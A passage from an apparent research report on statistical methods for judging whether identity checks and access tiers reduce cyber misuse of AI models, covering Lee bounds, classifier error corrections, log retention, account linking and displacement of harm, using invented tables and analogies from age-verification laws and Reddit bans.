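Harm per user is defined under both policies only for always-users, so they are the natural group for studying a change in behaviour. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* sets out the objection that nobody can identify the members of such a group, and that an effect on an unknown and perhaps tiny part of the population may be of little use to a decision-maker. Most users of a popular model would probably accept an identity check, so the group is unlikely to be tiny here, but a provider still couldn't identify its members.

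Lee developed his bounds to find out whether Job Corps raised wages or only helped people find work. Four years after random assignment, about 61% of the programme group had jobs, compared with 57% of the control group. Lee assumes that the programme never keeps anyone from having a job, so the employed people in the control group would have had jobs either way. About 6.8% of the employed people in the programme group have jobs only because of it. Nobody knows which ones they are, so Lee calculates the average wage of the others under the two most extreme assumptions. Removing the bottom 6.8% of wages gives the highest possible average, and removing the top 6.8% gives the lowest.

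Lee's range for the effect on wages is about −2% to +9%. An older method, which fills in the missing wages with the highest or lowest plausible values, gives a range of −75% to +80%. The width of Lee's range depends on the difference between the two employment rates, not on how many wages are missing. At week 90, when the rates were almost equal, his range was 4.2% to 4.3%, although 54% of people had no wage to observe.

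### Why the bounds fail for rare misuse

In a hypothetical trial, a provider randomly assigns 100,000 eligible people to each of two groups and requires an identity check in only one. As in Job Corps, the policy moves people in only one direction, but here it moves them out of the observed sample rather than into it. Monitoring is perfect, and a misuser is an active user with at least one harmful session.

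| Group (invented) | People assigned | Active users | Misusers | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 1.0% |
| Check | 100,000 | 40,000 | 320 | 0.8% |

Everyone active in the group with the check is an always-user, so the always-users' misuse rate with the check is 0.8%. The 50,000 active users in the other group include about 40,000 always-users and 10,000 people whom a check would have driven away. The provider doesn't know how many of that group's 500 misusers are always-users.

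- If all 500 are always-users, the always-users' misuse rate without the check is 500/40,000, or 1.25%. The check then lowers it by 0.45 percentage points.
- If all 500 are among the 10,000 potential leavers, the always-users' rate without the check is zero. The check then raises it by 0.8 points.

The effect on always-users is therefore somewhere between −0.45 and +0.8 percentage points. At the low end, the check would have made them much better behaved. At the high end, it would have turned 320 harmless people into misusers, which is hard to believe but consistent with the data. Deng's estimator with a single cell would give −0.2 points, which is within the range but correct only if the leavers misused the model at the same 1% rate as everyone else.

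More participants would not narrow this range, because it comes from leavers outnumbering misusers rather than from chance. Every misuser could be a leaver, so the always-users' misuse rate without the check could be zero. Because a check can't lower a rate of zero, the bounds can never show that it reduces misuse among always-users. They can show that it increases misuse, but only if the check group has more misusers than the other group despite having fewer users.

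The data would show an improvement only if the number of leavers were smaller than the fall in the number of misusers, which is 180 here. If only 100 people left, and there were still 500 misusers before the check and 320 after it, at least 400 of the original 500 would be always-users. The effect would then lie between −0.36 and −0.16 points, a clear improvement. But 100 leavers is only one user in 500, which seems unlikely for a passport check.

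Wages are much easier to handle than misuse because nearly everyone's wage is within a fairly narrow range, so removing 6.8% of workers can't change the average very much. With misuse, 1% of users account for the whole outcome, and the analyst has to remove 20% of users without knowing which ones.

Because assignment was random, comparing everyone assigned establishes that the check removed about 180 misusers in total, but not how much of that effect came from participation and how much from behaviour. The participation effect could be anything from zero to a loss of 500 misusers, and the behaviour effect anything from 180 fewer misusers to 320 more. A provider that cares only about total misuse through its model doesn't need to know the split.

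### Narrowing the range with past behaviour

Lee shows that traits recorded before the trial can narrow the bounds. The analyst calculates bounds within each group of similar people and then averages them. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, shows under simplifying assumptions that the width of the bounds is proportional to the variation in outcomes that the traits don't explain. If the traits predicted the outcome perfectly, the bounds would shrink to a single number. A provider therefore needs traits that predict misuse, most obviously an account's past record.

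Suppose that in the invented trial, 1,000 of the 50,000 active users without the check were previously flagged for misuse, and these 1,000 include 400 of the 500 misusers. What the provider can learn depends on how many flagged accounts the check drives away.

| Flagged accounts still active with the check (invented) | Misusers without the check who must be always-users | Range for the effect on always-users (percentage points) |
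|---|---|---|
| 950 of 1,000 | At least 350 | −0.45 to −0.075 |
| 500 of 1,000 | Possibly none | −0.45 to +0.8 |

If only 50 flagged accounts leave, at least 350 of the misusers would have stayed, and the bounds show that the check improved behaviour. If 500 leave, the flags do not narrow the range. Good records therefore help most when the check fails at its purpose of driving suspicious accounts away. Finer records might help when 500 leave, for example if nearly all the misuse came from a few accounts that stayed.

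With many traits, an analyst would probably use machine learning to predict who misuses the model and who leaves. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) develops a way to use such predictions that doesn't require the prediction model to be correct. A poor prediction model makes the results less precise but doesn't produce a false conclusion.

### When people move in both directions

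Like Deng's estimator, Lee's bounds assume monotonicity, meaning that a policy moves people in one direction only. In Job Corps, this assumption would fail if the programme found work for some people while its counsellors persuaded others to leave work to study. Access tiers usually violate it.

Without that assumption, an analyst can still calculate a range using a method by Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin, which Lee describes. It works when the active shares of the two groups add up to more than 100%, since some people must then be always-users. In the invented trial, the shares are 50% and 40%. All the active users without the check could be people it would drive away, and all the active users with it could be people it attracted. There might be no always-users, so the method gives no information about them. Most access policies would have the same problem, because the eligible population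 normally includes many people who don't use the model.

Lee also suggests a limited check on monotonicity for cases where both groups have the same share of active users. If the assumption holds, the active users in both groups should have had similar traits before the trial. If a provider found equal shares but far more security professionals among the active users in one group, it would know that the treatment had led some people to use the service and kept others from using it.

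Semenova relaxes the assumption by letting the direction of selection depend on recorded traits. For an access tier, the analyst could assume that security professionals only join and that other people only leave. Among professionals, the extra users are in the group with the tier, so the analyst removes the most or least harmful users from that group. Among everyone else, the analyst removes them from the group without the tier. In Job Corps, Semenova found that the original assumption fails, because the programme raised employment for some kinds of people and lowered it for others. Her range for the effect on wages at week 90 is 4.0% to 4.6%. In the Oregon Medicaid lottery, her bounds came close to a single number, while the conventional bounds could not show whether the effect was positive or negative.

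Data on rare misuse would probably not give such tidy results. Semenova's statistical theory requires outcomes that vary continuously, as wages roughly do, but misuse is zero for most users. Lee's simpler procedure can handle this by ordering people with identical outcomes arbitrarily before removing any, but it doesn't allow for a policy that brings some people into the sample and drives others out.

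Traits may also fail to predict whether a tier makes someone join or leave. For example, a tier may attract some penetration testers while its face scan drives others away. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) proposes bounds for this situation that assume only a small share of people move against the main direction. These bounds could work for a check that deters most of the people it affects and draws a few unexpected joiners, but not for a tier designed to attract one group and deter another.

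Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the bounds easier to use in realistic trials, though it doesn't solve the problem of rare outcomes. Providers may want to randomise separately within countries or subscription plans to balance these across the two groups. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) proves that Lee's bounds remain valid, and as narrow as the data allow, if the same share of people in each category faces the check. *Conformalized Lee Inference* (2026) constructs ranges for the effect on an individual instead of the average effect, still assuming that people move in only one direction.

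*Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds With Multilayered Sample Selection* (Kroft, Mourifié and Vayalinkal, 2024, revised February 2025) considers training that changes both whether people work and which firms they work for. Lee's bounds then cover a mixture of the effect of training on wages within firms and the difference in pay between firms. An access programme with several tiers has the same structure. If a new check leads some organisations to move from a basic tier to one with far weaker safeguards, their misuse may rise because of the new tier. The bounds would combine that rise with any change in how people behave within a given tier, even if every user stayed with the provider.

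## Where usage logs break the assumptions

Most of the invented examples so far have assumed perfect monitoring, with a log that contains every harmful session and no false alarms. A real log contains only the sessions that the provider's classifiers flagged, judged by the rules in force at the time and drawn from the conversations the provider kept. An access policy can change what is flagged, which rules apply or what is kept without changing how much harm people do. The corrections described so far, from weighting to Lee's bounds, take the harm figures as given, so they would not remove errors in them.

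### Detection that changes with the policy

An identity check may well raise the detection rate, which is the share of true misuse that monitoring records as misuse. For example, once a provider knows that a customer is a dentist, a long series of questions about industrial control systems looks more unusual.

Suppose that in the larger invented example, monitoring catches 50% of harmful sessions under the old policy and 80% under the new one. True harm falls by 40%, from 10,000 sessions a month to 6,000, but logged harm falls by only 4%, from 5,000 to 4,800. Because the number of active users also falls, the observed misuse rate rises by 13%, which would make the policy look like a failure.

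The error can also make the policy look more effective than it is. Malicious users who get past a check are probably better than average at hiding what they are doing. If detection fell from 80% to 50%, a drop in logged harmful sessions from 8,000 to 3,000, or 63%, would reflect an actual drop from 10,000 to 6,000, or 40%.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They think AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, though they acknowledge better detection may have contributed to the rise.

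Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk attackers in each half of the year. If the company always catches 40% of the low-risk attackers, but its detection of high-risk ones improves from 20% to 50%, the high-risk share of banned accounts rises from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, but that evidence comes from the same banned accounts, which they selected because the records were detailed enough to classify.

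Detection also varies by subject. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used *Clio*, an Anthropic system in which AI models summarise conversations and group similar ones, to audit the company's safety classifiers. They compared how often the classifiers flagged each group with another model's rating of how concerning the group was. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group asking for extremely violent and sexual novels and only 31% in a group asking for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. If users switched from role-play to novels, flags could nearly double without any change to the classifiers.

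One fix is to run the same classifier over the conversations from both periods. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from websites where people tried out and compared AI models in 2023. One moderation classifier labelled them all, so differences between the 25 models cannot come from different detectors.

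Differences between models in the share of risky conversations can still come from different users, or from what the models wrote. In the LMSYS collection, *RAW* (2026) counts 6% of conversations with Claude-1 as risky and 34% of those with Vicuna-33B. In WildChat, another public collection, the figure for GPT-4.1-mini is 82%. *RAW* identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, which reveal little about who they were. Many LMSYS users were deliberately testing the models, so their rate would be a poor baseline for the paying customers of an access programme.

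A stronger fix is to sample sessions whether or not monitoring flagged them, and to label them independently of the monitoring system. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures harmful content this way. Each day the company samples what users saw, and an AI model labels the sample against written policies while human experts check some of the labels. Pinterest's enforcement models influence which items enter the sample but don't label them, so the measured rate doesn't change just because the company enforces a rule more strictly.

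For an AI provider, the calculation might look like this.

| Sessions (invented) | Total | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 995,000 | 9,950 | 5 | 500 |

Reviewers read one in five flagged sessions and one in a hundred of the rest, so each harmful session they find counts as five if it was flagged and a hundred if it wasn't. This gives an estimated 3,500 harmful sessions, of which the classifier flagged about 86%. But reviewers found only five harmful sessions among those the classifier hadn't flagged, so the number it missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,200.

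Dobi and colleagues report that using risk scores to choose the sample multiplied the share of violating items in it by 6 to 11. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. A small access programme would have difficulty detecting changes that small. If 0.2% of sessions are harmful, a simple random sample of 10,000 contains about 20 harmful ones, with a margin of error of about ±44%, which is larger than the 40% fall in the invented example.

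Providers can also report what each detection method found, which would let anyone comparing periods set aside a detector that had changed. Anthropic does this for child sexual abuse material. It sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. But its figure for the previous half-year is a single total of 5,005, which counts pieces of content instead of reports.

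### False alarms

Monitoring also flags harmless sessions. A classifier's sensitivity, or detection rate, is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions it does not flag.

Suppose that a service has 1,000,000 sessions in a month, that 0.2% of them are harmful, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The classifier would flag 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful sessions and 998 of the 998,000 harmless ones, so 38% of its flags would be false despite the high specificity.

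False alarms make a drop in misuse look smaller because they continue when misuse falls. If harmful sessions drop by 40%, to 1,200, the classifier flags 960 of them plus 999 harmless ones, so total flags fall by only 25%.

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers, derives it by adding up the true and false flags and solving for the true share:

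- flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)
- true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented month, the flagged share is 0.002598, and the correction gives (0.002598 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.002, which is the true share.

A provider that only wants the difference between two periods may need less. If both error rates stay constant, the false alarms nearly cancel. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI-designed drugs, shows that the measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Here that factor is 0.799, so a true fall of 0.080 percentage points appears as 0.064.

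A tier for defenders will probably change the error rates, though. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged several groups of programming questions related to security. To use invented numbers again, if a classifier wrongly flags 1% of defenders' sessions and a new tier raises those sessions from 100,000 to 150,000, false alarms rise by 500 with no change to the classifier and no extra misuse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the grader makes the same errors on all of them. A provider should therefore measure the error rates separately for each tier in each period.

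When misuse is rare, the correction depends heavily on the classifier's exact specificity. If it were 99.8% instead of 99.9%, the same 2,598 flags would mean that 0.075% of sessions were harmful, not 0.2%. At 99.7%, the formula gives a negative number.

Measuring specificity that closely takes a lot of reviewing. A provider that checked 10,000 harmless sessions and found 10 false alarms could conclude only that the false alarm rate was between about 0.05% and 0.18%, which would put true misuse anywhere from 0.10% to 0.26%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the corrected estimate is zero whenever the flagged share is below 3.2%. This matters little when similar points are common, but the same error rate would reduce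 the estimate to zero for any realistic rate of misuse.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studies mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, which are equally rare, appearing in about one report in a thousand. It applies the correction only within a group of likely matches, where the share of positives is about a thousand times higher and a few false alarms matter much less. A provider could do the same with sessions that a broad filter picks out, but it would still have to sample the remaining sessions to find what the filter missed.

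Published estimates of rare behaviour have the same weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They were not studying misuse and excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, but their method would suit a misuse study. A small model screened 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, and a larger one rated those that remained. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

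More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, and the screen kept almost 90% of the moderate and severe cases. Neither figure measures specificity for severe cases, and one false severe rating in every 1,300 conversations would produce the entire 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

The correction also requires the monitor's sensitivity to be measured in the same unit as the rate being corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a weak automated monitor for AI agents that handle transactions, measured how many types of defect the monitor caught, but its correction required the number of individual conversation turns caught. It therefore treats its corrected figures as only a rough guide. The unit matters for misuse because accounts with more harmful sessions are more likely to be flagged.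 If monitoring has a 50% chance of catching each harmful session, independently of the others, it flags 75% of accounts with two such sessions and 87.5% of accounts with three. In the larger invented example, flagged malicious accounts would then fall by 53%, from 3,750 to 1,750, while the true number fell by 60%.

*Catching One in Five* also points out that no correction can help when the monitor flags nothing. That could easily happen in a tier with 25 users, and it would provide very little evidence about whether they misused the model.

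Appeals provide some evidence about wrongful bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company overturned bans in about 4% of appeals in the second half of 2024. The rate was 3% in the second half of 2025 and 11% in the first half of 2026. Bans may have become less accurate, or Anthropic may have found more of its mistakes because identity checks, which began in that last period, gave some wrongly flagged people a new way to clear themselves. There was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and nobody knows how many of the other bans were wrong.

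### The same request under different tiers

An access tier changes which requests count as misuse. Anthropic includes exploit development in Red Team Access but not in Defense Access, so the same request may be blocked for one user and authorised for another.

Suppose 100 penetration testers each ask for ten exploits a month, and the provider flags all 1,000 requests. It then approves 70 of the testers for a higher tier and stops counting their requests as misuse. Logged misuse falls by 70%, although the requests haven't changed. If the provider instead applied the same classifier to every tier, it would keep flagging the approved testers' work, and logged misuse would rise as they made more use of their new access.

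Permission can also depend on who the work is for. By default, Anthropic's approval covers work on an organization's own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval to serve clients. A firm that tests a client's network without that approval breaks the programme's terms even if the client invited the test. An intruder who takes over an approved account may be able to develop an exploit that appears in the log as legitimate work.

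A flagged session may also be only an attempt at misuse. If the model used to refuse a malicious user's request and now completes it, the log contains one flagged session from each period, but only the second session did any harm. The provider should record whether the model helped as well as what the user asked for.

The main fix is to apply one definition of harm to samples from both periods, with reviewers who don't know the user's tier or the date. Activities that Anthropic prohibits in every tier, such as denial-of-service attacks and extortion, are the easiest to compare, but they leave out the requests the tiers were designed to handle. For those requests, reviewers need evidence that the target's owner agreed to the test. Anthropic already requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, so it could ask for the approvals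 for a random sample of tests.

### Conversations the provider doesn't keep

Members of Anthropic's cyber programme generally have to let the company retain their data. But Anthropic says an organization that already has an exemption for Claude Mythos or for Claude Fable (the company's most capable generally available model) can use the programme for internal work with no retention. The log therefore covers some members better than others.

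Log coverage also changes over time. Anthropic introduced a retention requirement for Mythos-class models that affected business customers with zero-retention agreements. Consumer conversations were already subject to retention. In September 2026, the company began to back away from the requirement after customers objected (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The replacement lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves and rolls out in phases from autumn 2026.

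In the larger invented example, suppose one group of customers accounts for a fifth of harmful sessions in both periods. If the group had zero-retention agreements before and the new policy makes them accept retention, logged harmful sessions fall from 8,000 to 6,000, a drop of 25% instead of the actual 40%. If the group's sessions were retained before and the new policy exempts them, logged harmful sessions fall from 10,000 to 4,800, a drop of 52%.

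The provider can avoid this error by comparing only customers whose data it kept in both periods, and stating what share of usage they represent. The result may not apply to other customers. A bank that insists on zero retention may have very little misuse, but intruders who steal its credentials would get the same privacy.

Deletion also makes past usage harder to reconstruct. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. If unflagged conversations are deleted sooner, the old log increasingly consists of conversations the old classifier flagged. A better classifier can remove false alarms from that log but can't find the misuse the old one missed. A provider that plans to evaluate a policy should therefore label a random sample from the earlier period before the data expire.

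Sharma and colleagues could not use ordinary Claude.ai data to study trends because it did not go back far enough. They instead used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

Privacy protections can also remove rare misuse from a summary. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of whether such summaries leak private information, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. If a policy reduced some kind of misuse from 80 conversations to 40, a summary with that minimum would no longer show it, although half of it continued. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic drops these thresholds for safety investigations and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even then, they do not consider Clio useful for finding a single extreme case.

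### Accounts and people

Suppose each malicious person in the larger invented example held four accounts before the policy, and the identity check limits everyone to one. Over six months, monitoring flags every account the malicious people use. The table shows how the measures change.

| Measure over six months (invented) | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious people | 5,000 | 2,000 | −60% |
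| Flagged accounts | 20,000 | 2,000 | −90% |
| Harmful sessions | 60,000 | 36,000 | −40% |

Counting flagged accounts exaggerates the benefit of identity checks, because when one person merges four accounts into one, the count falls by three even though that person is still a user. Harmful sessions are a safer measure because their number doesn't depend on how many accounts they are spread over.

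Real operations can involve far more than four accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several companies that secretly used Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributes 273 fraudulent accounts to Zhipu, 5,380 to Moonshot and nearly 5,000 to one of two pools that Alibaba used. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba moved its traffic to the other, so further bans would have raised the number of banned accounts without adding a new offender. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how many accounts a typical malicious user has.

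One account can also represent many people. Moonshot was passing on requests from its own customers, almost 300,000 of them in ten days. In another case in the same report, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Their sessions would have appeared in the log under the key owner's name.

Some companies count groups of accounts instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. This is closer to a count of offenders, but a network can be one person or a large organization. The figure also isn't comparable with Anthropic's millions of banned accounts.

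A provider can estimate the number of people by linking accounts that share payment details, devices or patterns of use. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio exposed a group of accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. The provider has to use the same linking method before and after the identity check begins. Passport details would make linking much easier afterwards, but earlier accounts don't have them, so using them would make the number of separate offenders appear to fall.

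### Checks that follow a flag

Anthropic runs some identity checks after it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail them, according to its September report. A simple before-and-after comparison of the checked accounts is therefore misleading.

Suppose a provider flags 1,000 accounts in March and checks all of them. Of these, 600 were one-off false alarms. The other 400 belong to malicious users who carry on as before and trigger flags again in April. The number of flagged accounts in the group falls by 60%, even though the check did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects real misuse, because a provider is most likely to flag someone in a month when they misuse the system more than usual.

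The rule for choosing accounts also affects which users are checked. If 0.1% of harmless sessions trigger a false alarm, a person with 3,000 harmless sessions can expect three. Checking anyone with three flags would therefore pick out heavy users, while a rule based on the share of flagged sessions would pick out different people. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) compares similar rules for choosing 25 social media accounts that receive abuse. Only one account appeared on both the list based on the number of flagged replies and the list based on their share.

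That study also measures the chosen accounts on data it did not use to choose them, which is a good fix for the identity-check problem. The provider can randomly split each account's March sessions into two halves, select accounts using one half and calculate their baseline misuse from the other. One-off false alarms would mostly be absent from the second half, so they would no longer inflate the baseline. The split does not account for people who would have stopped anyway, so the provider also needs a comparison group of similar flagged accounts that it didn't check.

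Bans are a poor outcome measure because the identity check can cause them. If 200 of the 1,000 people ignored the identity prompt and lost their accounts, enforcement would appear to have increased even if none of them had misused the service. The provider should record the reason for each ban and each check, since some checks are not triggered by a flag.

### New models and new rules at the same time

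Anthropic introduced its October 2026 tiers together with new models. Anthropic says the earlier single tier covered Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5, whereas the new tiers start with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. An analyst who compared September's logs with November's and attributed the difference to the tiers would also be counting the effect of the new models.

The direction of the error is hard to guess. A more capable model may attract more attackers and help them more, but it may also have better safeguards. In the larger invented example, harmful sessions fall by 4,000, from 10,000 to 6,000. If the new model alone would have raised them to 12,000, the access policy prevented 6,000. If better safeguards alone would have lowered them to 7,000, the policy prevented 1,000.

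The earlier identity checks have a similar problem. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to ask more users for identification, in the same month that it launched a Mythos model and then suspended access to it. Bans can also fall sharply without identity checks. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 37% fewer in the following six months.

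In their trend study, Sharma and colleagues try to separate some of these causes. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The riskiest subjects, such as relationships, became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the rise. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharpest increase, but the rise happened gradually over several months. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the rise to any single cause.

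A provider evaluating its own policy can keep a dated record of every change to its models, classifiers, retention rules and access requirements. It can also compare results on a model that was available under both policies, although people who stay with an older model may not be typical. Making the changes at different times would be better, but Anthropic's schedule makes that difficult. On 15 December 2026, ten weeks after the new tiers opened, Defense Access will start requiring phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived access keys. Data on the October rules alone will therefore cover only those ten weeks.

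## Harm that moves out of the provider's logs

Even a complete and accurate log covers only one provider's service. If an intruder responds to an identity check by switching to another company's model, the harmful sessions disappear from the log, but the victims are no better off. A regulator deciding whether to require identity checks must count this displaced harm, as must a provider that says its check made the world safer, although a provider that only wants to know what people do with its own product can ignore it.

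### Harm through one model and harm in the world

In the larger invented example, harm through the model falls by 4,000 sessions a month. Suppose that half of the 3,000 malicious users who leave turn to another model and each run 1.5 harmful sessions a month there. That adds 1,500 × 1.5 = 2,250 sessions, so harm in the world falls by only 1,750. In general:

- change in harm in the world = change in harm through the model + displaced harm
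- displaced harm = Σ n × (x1 − x0)

Here x0 and x1 are the average monthly harm that an eligible person of a given type does by other means under the old and new policies. Only the increase counts as displacement, so someone who already ran one harmful session a month elsewhere and now runs 2.5 has displaced 1.5 sessions. The sum covers everyone eligible because people who stay with the provider may also move some of their work elsewhere.

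Displaced harm can also be negative, which means that harm moves into the provider's logs. If a new tier attracts an intruder who used to run three harmful sessions a month on a rival model and now runs them on this one, the provider logs three more harmful sessions a month, but the total across both models is unchanged.

The invented policy breaks even when displaced harm reaches 4,000 sessions, or 1.33 for each malicious leaver. These people used to run 6,000 sessions through the model, so the policy stops helping once they replace two-thirds of that harm elsewhere:

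break-even share = fall in harm through the model / harm the leavers used to do through it

If the users who stayed had behaved as before, the fall would have been 6,000 and the break-even share would have been 100%. The share is lower because the malicious users who stayed run 2,000 more sessions under the relaxed safeguards.

| Malicious leavers who switch (invented) | 1.5 sessions each elsewhere | 2 sessions each | 3 sessions each |
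|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −2,875 | −2,500 | −1,750 |
| 50% | −1,750 | −1,000 | +500 |
| 100% | +500 | +2,000 | +5,000 |

The table gives the monthly change in harm in the world. The provider's log shows the same fall of 4,000 in every case. The last column could apply if the other models had weaker safeguards than the model the users left.

All of this treats a session with one model as equal to a session with another. If a weaker model helps an intruder less, counting successful attacks would be better, but no provider can do that from its logs.

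### Age checks on adult websites

The best measurements of displacement come from age-verification laws for pornographic websites, which 25 US states have passed since 2023. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users who had installed tracking software. The laws took effect at different times, so the researchers could compare people in newly restricted states with people elsewhere during the same weeks. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites.

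| Where people spent the time | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that restricted access, reached normally | 50 | 0 |
| Sites that restricted access, reached through a VPN | 0 | 30 |
| Sites that never restricted access | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

A VPN, or virtual private network, makes a visitor appear to be somewhere else, so if Pornhub sorted its own visits by state, use from the blocked states would appear to almost vanish. Actual use of the sites that restricted access fell by 40%, and total time on adult sites fell by only 10%.

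Half of the 20 hours that the restricted sites lost went to their competitors. In the invented example, the same proportion would mean that 3,000 sessions were displaced and the overall total fell by only 1,000. But that proportion comes from ordinary adults looking for free videos, and there is no particular reason to expect the same of people trying to break into computers.

The panel contains no minors, the people the laws were meant to protect, and it misses private browsing. But Brown and colleagues could use the tracking software to look for visits to more than 200,000 smaller adult sites, and they found no meaningful shift towards them.

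*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied the same laws with Google search data. The researchers used a version of synthetic control, a method that uses trends in states without such a law to estimate what would have happened if a state with the law had not passed it. Over three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% below this estimate, while searches for XVideos and VPNs were 48.1% and 23.6% above it. The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance, and the results held up across 3,200 alternative estimates.

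We can't tell from these percentages how much use moved. Google reports searches for each term relative to that term's own peak, so we can't subtract the gain from the loss. Searches for "porn" rose by 4.3%, yet Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell.

VPNs also distort the comparison, because Google assigns a search to wherever the connection appears to be. If a Texan searches for Pornhub through a server in another state, the search is missing from the Texas figures and may be counted in a state that the researchers are using as a comparison.

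### Bans on online communities

In 2015, Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist forum r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to examine whether the hate speech moved elsewhere on the site. More accounts than expected stopped using Reddit, and those that stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%. Members of the banned forums moved to many others, but hate speech in those forums did not change significantly.

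So there was little displacement within Reddit. But many of the people who left Reddit moved to a network that did not moderate them, according to the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*. The researchers said the ban had made the trolls "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet less hateful.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studies r/The_Donald and r/Incels, two communities that set up their own websites and urged members to move there after Reddit sanctioned them. It looks for sudden changes at the time of the move, both in each community as a whole and among individual users whose accounts it could match across Reddit and the new site. Activity fell in both communities, but signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among users from r/The_Donald. The invented access policy also produces a smaller group that behaves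 worse.

The fall in activity may not extend to AI misuse. A forum is useful to its members because other people are there, so it loses value when some of them don't move. An intruder working alone needs a capable model, whether or not other people use it.

A provider might learn more by withdrawing a capability but leaving accounts open, because it could then see what the same users did next, at least on its own service. Reddit did something similar in June 2020, when it closed thousands of forums without banning their users. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) studies that change using nearly all the comments on the site.

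### South Korea's real-name rule

A rule that covers every large service leaves people fewer alternatives. In July 2007, South Korea began requiring websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors to verify users' real names before letting them post. The rule covered 37 sites at first. Users could still post under nicknames, but the authorities could trace them.

*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) compared political discussion on two of these sites before and after the law, and also with the same months a year earlier. The law should have had less effect on the site that had always displayed real names than on the one that displayed nicknames.

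On the nickname site, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after. A year earlier it had risen over the same period, from 6.0% to 6.7%. On the real-name site it stayed at 4.7%. This is fairly good evidence that the law made discussion on the nickname site more polite, at least for a while.

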